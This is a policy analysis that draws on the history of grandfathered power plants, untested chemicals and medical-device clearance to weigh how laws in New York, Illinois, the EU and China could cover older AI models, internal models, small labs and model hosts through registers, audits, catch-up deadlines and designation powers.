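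Other studies are less consistent. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation increased the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no link between a plant's age and its emissions. He suggests that new plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so the old ones may not have been dirtier. Another study found that exempting old organic chemical plants kept otherwise unprofitable ones open. Bialek and colleagues cite a study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing that found no significant effect on the age of facilities.

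The Government Accountability Office's 2012 comparison covered 3,443 fossil-fuel units, of which 1,485 had started operating by 1978. These older units produced 45% of the electricity in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide, or about 3.6 times as much per megawatt-hour as the newer units. These figures alone can't show the effect of grandfathering, though people often quote them that way, because coal supplied 93% of the older units' electricity, while many newer units burned gas, which contains very little sulphur. A more useful comparison is among coal units alone, where 26% of the older ones had sulphur controls, compared with 63% of the newer ones.

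Legal scholars disagree about whether regulating old power plants would have worked better than exempting them. In *Struggling for Air*, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke call the exemption a tragic flaw in the Clean Air Act. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts that regulating the old plants as they wanted would have worked. The record of the last few years won't settle the question, because the government now keeps some coal plants open for reasons other than the exemption. According to Mint's *Trump EPA Ends Climate Regulations for Power Plants*, the Trump administration has ordered some not to retire as planned, partly to meet demand from data centres.

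### Chemicals that nobody had to test

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required American companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but let them go on making the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in commerce without any review. The EPA could order tests on an existing chemical, but normally only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it.

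By 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups. Asbestos was the most famous failure. The EPA banned most uses in 1989 after ten years of work, but an appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991 because the agency hadn't shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. The EPA didn't ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, until 2024.

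New chemicals didn't get much scrutiny either. Companies had to notify the EPA but didn't have to run safety tests first, and only about 15% of the notices included any health or safety test data. Because the rule for new chemicals was easy to meet, it probably gave companies little reason to stay with old ones. The main harm was that, decades later, the government still didn't know which of the old chemicals were dangerous.

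Congress ended the blanket exemption in 2016. The EPA must now sort existing chemicals by priority, evaluate the high-priority ones by a deadline, and regulate any that pose an unreasonable risk. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. The agency asked companies which chemicals they still used, and about 41,000 of the 86,000 on its list were active. The law requires it to have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time. Each takes about three years, so at the minimum pace the EPA would finish fewer than 700 in a century. It doesn't need to evaluate all 41,000, because many are probably harmless, but it has little information for choosing which ones to evaluate.

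European law distinguished more sharply between new and existing chemicals. A company that wanted to sell a new chemical after September 1981 had to test it, even at volumes as low as 10 kilograms a year, while about 100,000 existing substances needed no tests. Twenty years later, the existing substances still made up more than 99% of the volume on the market, and companies had introduced fewer than 3,000 new ones. Stavins's model predicts this pattern when complying with the rules costs much more for new products than for existing ones, though other things also affect how many chemicals companies invent.

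The EU replaced this system in 2007 with REACH, a regulation that treats old and new substances alike. A company must register any substance it makes or imports in amounts of a tonne or more a year, and supply safety data. Without a registration, it can't sell the substance. Companies that had pre-registered their existing substances could keep selling them without a full registration until a deadline that depended on volume.

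| Volume per company per year | Deadline for existing substances |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more, and some especially hazardous substances at lower volumes | 30 November 2010 |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 31 May 2013 |
| 1 to 100 tonnes | 31 May 2018 |

Companies pre-registered about 143,000 substances and had registered about 21,500 by the last deadline. Many companies pre-registered substances just in case, because it was so easy, so the difference doesn't mean that REACH drove 120,000 chemicals off the market.

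The EU got through its old chemicals much faster than the US mainly because REACH made sellers provide the data, while the American law made the government justify asking for it. The speed somewhat reduced the quality of registrations. German government scientists reported in 2018 that about a third of the high-volume registrations they checked lacked required information, and the EU later raised the minimum share of registrations that officials must check from 5% to 20%.

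### Medical devices that inherited an exemption

The United States began regulating most medical devices on 28 May 1976. Manufacturers could keep selling devices already on the market, including the riskiest kinds (Class III), until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for proof that a given type was safe and effective.

A company with a 1975 hip implant could therefore go on selling it, while a competitor with a nearly identical new one would have needed years of clinical evidence. To avoid this unfairness, Congress let companies sell a new device if they could show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one on the market before the law. The FDA also accepted comparisons with later devices that it had cleared in the same way. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours on a full approval.

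The arrangement avoided the problem with coal plants, because new devices cost little more to bring to market than old ones and manufacturers had no reason to keep selling outdated models. But the exempt group kept growing, whereas exempt boilers are eventually retired. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to require full approval for the remaining old Class III types or move them to a lower class. The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the agency still hadn't finished, and that it had cleared 228 Class III devices between 2003 and 2007 by comparing them with existing devices.

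Each device has to resemble an earlier one, but the last in a chain of such comparisons may also differ a great deal from the first. DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip reached the US market this way in 2005, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one and surgeons were replacing roughly one in eight within five years. Researchers later traced its chain of comparisons through more than 95 earlier devices, including some that manufacturers had stopped selling because they failed too often. The FDA didn't require full approval for this type of hip until 2016, forty years after the law.

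The overall harm from the comparison route is less clear. One study found that 80 of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved products cleared through it. But most devices reach the market that way, so the figure doesn't show that they fail more often than fully approved ones. Quick clearance also brings safer designs to patients sooner.

### Which parts of the record apply to AI

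These studies are about boilers, cars, chemicals and implants, so applying their findings to AI is an inference. AI differs most in how quickly products are replaced. Boilers last for decades, while leading closed models released in 2025 stay on sale for 12 to 16 months. A developer that kept selling only an old model would also lose customers, because a two-year-old model is a worse product than its successor, whereas a 1970s boiler makes the same electricity as a new one.

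So far, the rules for new models are also cheap to follow. Bialek and colleagues cite an estimate that pollution controls accounted for 20–27% of a coal plant's capital cost. Meeting all the duties would probably cost even a large AI developer only a small fraction of what it spends on a training run, and no developer would keep an old model on sale for years to avoid that expense.

This could change if a law required approval before release. A wait of 496 days, the average for a coal boiler permit, is longer than most of those models stay on sale. Developers would have good reason to keep selling and improving exempt models while they waited, and the definition of a modification would matter as much as it did for Duke's boilers.

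The economic argument implies that exempt AI models would stay in use longer, but that wouldn't necessarily increase total harm. Keeping old boilers in use increases pollution because new ones are cleaner. Newer AI models tend to have better safeguards but also more dangerous abilities, so keeping an older model in use might increase the risk from easy jailbreaks while reducing the risk of a serious cyberattack.

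The closest match to New Source Review is the EU's exemption for existing high-risk systems, which ends only when the provider makes a significant design change. The seller of an exempt hiring tool has a reason to avoid changing the design, even if a change would make the tool fairer or more accurate. Such tools can also stay in use much longer than the models behind chatbots, since employers build their procedures around them. Regulators could reduce the problem by letting sellers keep the exemption when a change only fixes a safety fault. They would need to define such fixes narrowly, because a seller could describe nearly any upgrade as a safety improvement, much as power companies described rebuilding as maintenance.

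Data centres also resemble power plants in that the buildings last for decades and owners can replace the equipment inside. If a law exempts existing sites but restricts "upgrading" them, owners and regulators will probably argue over each new batch of chips, as happened with boiler parts at power plants. Some developers of new sites already face New Source Review because they build their own power supply. In May 2026 the EPA proposed letting companies put up building shells and some foundations before getting a permit, according to the National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026).

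The usual argument for grandfathering, that retrofits cost too much, is much weaker for closed models. Adding a scrubber to an old power plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes the plant out of service. A developer can add a new filter to an old model for every customer at once, and can withdraw the model if the filter fails. Only changes that require retraining the model have costs similar to a scrubber's.

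The lesson from chemicals applies more directly to AI. If nobody has to test existing models, regulators may lack the evidence to justify requiring a test. Evidence about many AI models is easier to get, because outside testers can download an open-weight model or buy access to a closed one, and many tests take days, whereas a long-term toxicity study takes years. But outsiders can't test a model that its developer uses only internally, so a regulator would depend on the developer for evidence about it, as the EPA did for old chemicals.

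Medical devices show what could happen if AI developers can rely on an earlier model's assessment. The Illinois bill SB 3444 waives some requirements for a model that is not materially different from one already evaluated, much as the FDA clears new devices by comparing them with earlier ones. The bill's approach is safer in one way, because the earlier model must have been evaluated, whereas many pre-1976 devices never were. Small differences could still add up if each new model can serve as the baseline for the next without a full evaluation. The FDA has already cleared most AI-enabled medical devices by comparison with earlier products, although these devices are mainly narrow tools, such as software that reads scans.

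None of the three industries offers a good precedent for older open-weight models. A boiler eventually wears out, and a company that stops making a chemical stops adding to the supply. Removing an implant takes surgery, but the hospital usually knows which patient has it. Weights don't wear out, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, and no one has a list of the copies. REACH comes nearest to a usable precedent because its duties fall on whoever makes or imports a substance now, no matter who invented it. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on the companies that host an old model today.

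## Registers, recurring duties and phase-in periods

Under REACH, companies got extra time to register their old chemicals only if they first told EU officials which ones they made or imported. A register of AI developers or models gives a regulator the same kind of information without waiting for a new release. If somebody published a way around the safeguards of a widely used 2025 model, a regulator with a list of models and contacts would already know which companies offer the model and could question all of them that same day.

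A register's usefulness depends on what companies have to put in it, though no register makes a model safer by itself. Officials can use a list of companies to find out whom to call. With a list of models, they can also see which old models are still on sale and, if the list includes unreleased models, which of those staff are already using.

### Lists of companies in New York and Illinois

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). After that date, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement.

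The statement identifies the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners. A private company has to name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. The required items listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* do not include the company's models, so the developer of the older closed model, if large enough, has to register but doesn't have to list that model. The small lab and the efficient lab don't have to register.

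DIGIT may be able to obtain the missing list of models without new legislation. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so the form could ask which models a company sells or uses internally. A developer might object that the office can ask only for the items in the statute, but the act also lets the office consider additional reporting requirements. Companies must renew their statements when a frontier model changes owners, and DIGIT can hardly check that they do without knowing which models they have.

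Illinois has copied most of this. Its emergency management agency will keep the register from 1 January 2027, and companies must renew their statements every year instead of every two years. Both states will publish the names of the companies that have filed, which should help enforcement because a rival or employee can notice a missing name. Both divide the cost of running the system among the large developers.

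The penalty for not registering is small. Either state can charge $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That adds up to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue. New York's attorney general may also be able to seek up to $1 million, because the act's main penalty clause covers failing to transmit a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

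Small frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But the main penalty clauses in the laws from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly apply only to large developers. If a small lab hid an incident, New York would have to find out that the lab existed and then rely on some broader power, such as the attorney general's authority to sue businesses over repeated illegal conduct.

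### Lists of models in the EU and China

The EU's register is a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission must publish and keep current while protecting trade secrets. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations, so the notice may arrive months before launch.

This duty applies regardless of revenue, so the small lab has to notify the Commission if it plans to offer its model in the EU. The provider of an older model has extra time to comply, until August 2027. The efficient lab's model would be listed only if the Commission designated it. An internal model is listed only if its developer's use of it counts as putting it on the market.

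China's register covers services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that includes most public chatbots. The published list, which gives each model's name and company, had 302 entries at the end of 2024. By then, local offices had separately registered 105 applications that used a model already on file.

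The Chinese measures have no revenue or compute threshold and don't exempt services that were already running. Both labs would have to file if they served the Chinese public, and so would a company that built a chatbot on the older open-weight model. Companies must also report changes to the information in their algorithm filings and cancel the filings after shutting a service down, which keeps discontinued products from accumulating in the records.

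The security assessment mostly concerns what a chatbot will say. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on those the service shouldn't answer. Many of the questions concern political or unlawful content, and a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass. China has the broadest register of the four, but a regulator would learn little about catastrophic risk from its filings.

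| Register | What it lists | Small lab | Efficient lab | Older models | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Large frontier developers | No | No | Developer only | Developer only |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | No | No | Developer only | Developer only |
| EU | Models with systemic risk | Yes | Only if designated | By August 2027 | Only if essential to a product or service for others |
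| China | Public services, with their models and companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the public can use them | No |

### Quarterly summaries of internal use

From 2027, large frontier developers must send New York a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. Each summary is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's description of state guidance. The first should therefore arrive by 30 April 2027.

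WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the duty as filing "quarterly assessments", which is broader than the statute. The act requires summaries of assessments the developer has made, but doesn't itself require a new assessment each quarter. A developer that assessed internal risk once a year might have nothing to summarise for the other three quarters. Developers must follow their published frameworks, so how often they assess risk depends largely on what they wrote in them.

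The clause covers a developer's frontier models regardless of age, so a 2025 model that staff still use counts the same as one that finished training last week. It doesn't cover a model that the company only sells to customers, because the summaries concern internal use. The duty is therefore useful for the internal model but does almost nothing for the older closed model.

Quarterly reporting is also slow. If a company discovers a danger at a random point in the quarter, it has on average about 46 days until the quarter ends and another 30 to file, or roughly eleven weeks. In the worst case, the wait is about four months. If New York's schedule had applied to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, a summary for that quarter would have been due on 30 October. The 72-hour rule might not have required an earlier report, since it doesn't cover most incidents without deaths, injuries or catastrophic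 damage.

The public won't see these summaries, because New York exempts them from its freedom-of-information law. DIGIT will instead publish a yearly report, starting in 2028, with anonymised information about incidents. Secrecy makes it easier for companies to be frank, but only a few officials can notice a weak assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, and the attorney general's new AI enforcement unit was still recruiting in November. The state has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre could also test older models that are still on sale.

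Other states could share the work of reading the reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sending the reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act allows DIGIT to pass the summaries to other government bodies. Officials could then compare what a company told each state, although every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

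### Yearly audits in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine considers the most notable of the state's additions. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has followed its framework and met the act's rules on release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

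The audit formally covers every frontier model, because the framework applies to all of them. But the auditor checks the company's compliance and doesn't have to test any model. If the framework calls for tests only before launch, a developer can pass the audit in 2028 without anyone having retested its 2025 model. The audit's value for older models therefore depends on whether the framework requires reassessing them.

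The act addresses some obvious conflicts of interest. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as auditors of company accounts do.

The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". For a model deployed from 2028 to 2031, that means until 2036. If an old model caused serious harm in 2034, investigators could still find out what the auditor had seen.

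### Periodic reports that companies promise to publish

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026 and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. The reports are meant to cover all the models Anthropic offers to the public at the time, along with internal models that pose significant additional risk. An old model therefore stays in the reports until Anthropic withdraws it.

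A company can cover an old model very briefly in a report by arguing that a newer one is more capable and so sets the overall level of risk. Older models can be easier to jailbreak, so a useful report would compare safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic can also amend the policy. If a company made the same promise in the framework it publishes under state law, officials could penalise it for missing a report, at least until it changed the framework.

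The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a narrower version. Companies that sign it promise to update a model's safety report at least every six months, but only while the model is among the most capable ones they have on the market. They can also skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and conditions of use haven't changed. A company could stop updating the report on an older closed model once it had several better ones, even if millions of people still used the old one. The AI Act would still require the company to keep assessing the older model's systemic risk.

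A recurring duty could cover every model without requiring a full set of tests for each. A developer could retest its most capable model, its model with the weakest safeguards, and one or two others that the regulator picked at random. The developer would have a reason to keep all its models reasonably well maintained, because it couldn't know which ones the regulator would pick.

### When phased-in duties begin

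Registration under Illinois's law begins on 1 January 2027, but the enacted text delays the framework until 1 January 2028. Audits begin on that later date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act doesn't set a deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first report until 2029. Published guides differ on when the law begins. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, gives the registration date as the date the act enters into force.

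Suppose the small lab's revenue triples every year, from $50 million in 2026 to $150 million, $450 million and then $1.35 billion in 2029. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so the lab becomes a large developer on 1 January 2030. It needs a framework immediately and an auditor from 1 April. By then it has had a model above 10^26 operations for more than three years, and it had neither duty in 2029, though its revenue that year was well over the limit. Most of the delay comes from the revenue test, and the 90 days allowed for the auditor add little.

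An established company can also become a large frontier developer by starting to train its first frontier model. If a telephone company with $2 billion in revenue did so on 1 September 2028, it would qualify that day and need an auditor from 30 November. The 90-day delay makes more sense here, since nobody can usefully audit safety procedures in the week a company adopts them.

New York has no phase-in period for registration. A developer with revenue close to $500 million may not know until it closes its accounts in February that it should have registered on 1 January. A short extension for companies that have just crossed the threshold would do the public very little harm.

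South Korea delayed the penalties in its AI Basic Act but not the duties. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies had to comply from the first day, but those that waited would not be fined during that period. The delay lets officials see early which companies have trouble complying and why. But the largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so the end of the delay will change little for a big developer.

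For existing models, the length of the delay matters more than its form. If a closed model stays on sale for L months, is m months old when the rule starts, and its developer has D months to comply, then

months on sale under the new duty = L − m − D

and a result of zero or less means that the developer withdraws the model before the duty begins. Take a model with a 16-month life that is three months old when the rule starts:

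| Time allowed to comply | Months on sale under the new duty |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 6 months | 7 |
| 12 months | 1 |
| 24 months | 0 |

The EU gave providers of existing models 24 months to comply. A deadline that long still covers open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, and the few closed models that stay in service that long, but most closed models are retired before it arrives. A six-month deadline would match the notice OpenAI normally gives before retiring a widely available model. Lawmakers could also set an earlier date for the most heavily used models, as the EU's REACH regulation did for chemicals sold in the largest volumes.

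### Designating models and companies below a threshold

A designation power lets officials impose duties on a model or company that a numerical threshold misses. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's abilities, number of users, size and training data, among other things. This is the only tool in this section that could impose the full set of duties on the efficient lab without lowering the threshold for everyone.

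Designation takes time, however, and companies can contest it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a council of regulators designate large non-bank companies for stricter supervision. The council chose four: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation, partly because the council hadn't considered the cost to the company. By October 2018 the council had released the other three, leaving no company designated. GE Capital's release was arguably a success, since it had sold off much of its business and become less of a risk.

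AI regulators would have less time than the council did. If a model is on sale for 14 months and officials take eight to decide whether to designate it, the duties apply for less than half of that time. Published criteria and a deadline could speed up the decision, and a few duties, such as guarding the weights, could begin at once. The EU limits repeated challenges to its decisions by making a provider wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

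Officials also have to know about a model before they can designate it. That is easy with an efficient open-weight model, which a government laboratory can download and test, but much harder when a small lab has released nothing. An employee might then be the only source. Illinois protects certain safety staff at any frontier developer, large or small, who tell the state about a specific and substantial danger. The efficient lab's employees don't have that protection, because their employer isn't a frontier developer.

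Companies can fairly object that designation makes the law less predictable. A start-up that stays well below a compute threshold can plan on having no duties, but it can't be as sure of avoiding designation. This matters less if officials may designate only models that reach published test scores, because the start-up can then run the same tests.

### Duties on cloud companies and hosts

Cloud companies supply the computing power for training and running models, and some also host other companies' open-weight models. They can see activity that a regulator can't, such as a customer suddenly renting 20,000 chips for three months. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and have a way to shut down the customer's models quickly. In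 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

A rule requiring cloud companies to report AI developers would help officials find a small lab that rents its chips. An efficient lab is harder to spot because its training run is small enough to look like ordinary business use. A developer with its own data centre has no cloud company to report it.

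For older open-weight models, the useful duties fall on the company that runs the model for customers. That company can filter requests, watch for misuse, report incidents and list the models it offers in a register. A website that only stores the files for download can do much less. It could remove a model or publish a warning, but copies people have already downloaded would keep working.

New York's law penalizes "any person" who operates "a large frontier model", a term the act never defines, without a disclosure statement. That wording could seem to cover hosts, but only large frontier developers have to file a statement, so a court would probably not penalize a company that merely hosts somebody else's model.

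Hosting doesn't take much hardware. At about two operations per active parameter per token, a company that produces a billion tokens a day with the efficient lab's 40-billion-parameter model needs

2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 8 × 10^19 operations a day

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 can do about 3.5 × 10^19 floating-point operations a day. Chips usually run less efficiently than that when they generate text, and the host also needs enough memory for the weights, but a dozen or so chips might be enough. A rule that covered only the largest cloud companies would therefore miss many small hosts, while a rule for every host would burden businesses with only a few machines.

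The other serious objection is privacy. To detect misuse, a host has to examine what customers ask, and many businesses choose open-weight models because they don't want an AI company to read their documents. Automatic filters that keep no record unless they find something dangerous would partly address this concern. Strict rules for hosts could also push customers to run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors its use.

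### Exemptions that expire

An exemption with an end date has the same legal effect as a catch-up deadline if the date holds. As the date approaches, affected companies can ask legislators for more time, and they usually have more at stake than anyone who opposes an extension. A register makes an extension harder to justify, because officials can show how many models would benefit and how many of their developers have already complied. Legislators could also let a company apply for more time for one product, with a public explanation, instead of moving the date for everyone.

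Exemptions for old models could end on different dates for different duties, starting with the easiest to meet. A developer can register an old model in a day and put newer filters in front of it within weeks. Testing takes longer, and anything that requires retraining may never be worthwhile.

A data centre's exemption could end gradually as its chips are replaced. If an old site replaced a fifth of its original chips every year, and each new chip came under the safety conditions, 40% of the original chips would still be exempt after three years and none after five. The owner would never have to refit working equipment, and the two sides wouldn't have to argue about whether new chips count as an "upgrade" of the building. But the conditions would have to apply to what companies run on the chips, and inspectors would find it hard to tell which chips had done the work at a site with both old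 and new ones.

A law could bar commercial hosts from offering untested older open-weight models once the exemption expires. The developer, a host or a government laboratory could run the tests, and one set of results would serve every host. The rule would not affect people who run the models privately.

### The six cases under five designs

The table starts from the invented law in the first section, which requires a report before a company with more than $500 million in revenue releases a new model above 10^26 operations. Each column keeps everything in the columns to its left and adds one device:

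- The catch-up deadline requires one report, within six months, on each older model still available.
- The register lists all of a covered company's models above the threshold, including those it hasn't released, which is more than New York or Illinois now requires.
- The recurring duties are a yearly retest of every listed model and a quarterly report on internal use.
- The designation power lets officials bring in a model or a developer below the thresholds.

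In the first two and last two cases, the table assumes a large company whose models are above the compute threshold.

The register would cost very little compared with the catch-up deadline or yearly retests, since a developer already knows what models it has. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $500,000 per model and a large developer still sells eight older ones. The catch-up deadline would cost it $4 million once, and yearly retests would cost $4 million every year. The developer could reduce the bill by withdrawing models that few customers use, or the law could allow the sampling described above.

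| Test case | Release trigger alone | Plus a catch-up deadline | Plus a register | Plus recurring duties | Plus designation powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | Outside | One report, if still on sale after six months | Listed from the start | Retested every year | No change |
| Older open-weight model | Outside | One report from its developer | Listed by its developer | Retested every year; copies unaffected | Hosts covered only if the power extends to them |
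| Small lab | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside if officials find and designate it |
| Efficient lab | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside if officials designate it |
| Internal model | Outside until release | Outside until release | Listed, but not tested | Retested every year, with quarterly reports | No change |
| Old data centre | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless the register also lists sites | Models there covered; site outside | Outside, unless the power extends to sites |
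| Main added cost | A report for each release | Tests of old models, once | Form-filling and a small office | Tests every year, and staff to read the results | Less certainty for small firms; lawsuits |
| What it still misses | All six cases, unless the internal model is released | Internal models, small firms, later changes to old models | Any check on what the listed models can do | Firms and models below the thresholds; hosts | Models officials don't know about; private copies; sites |
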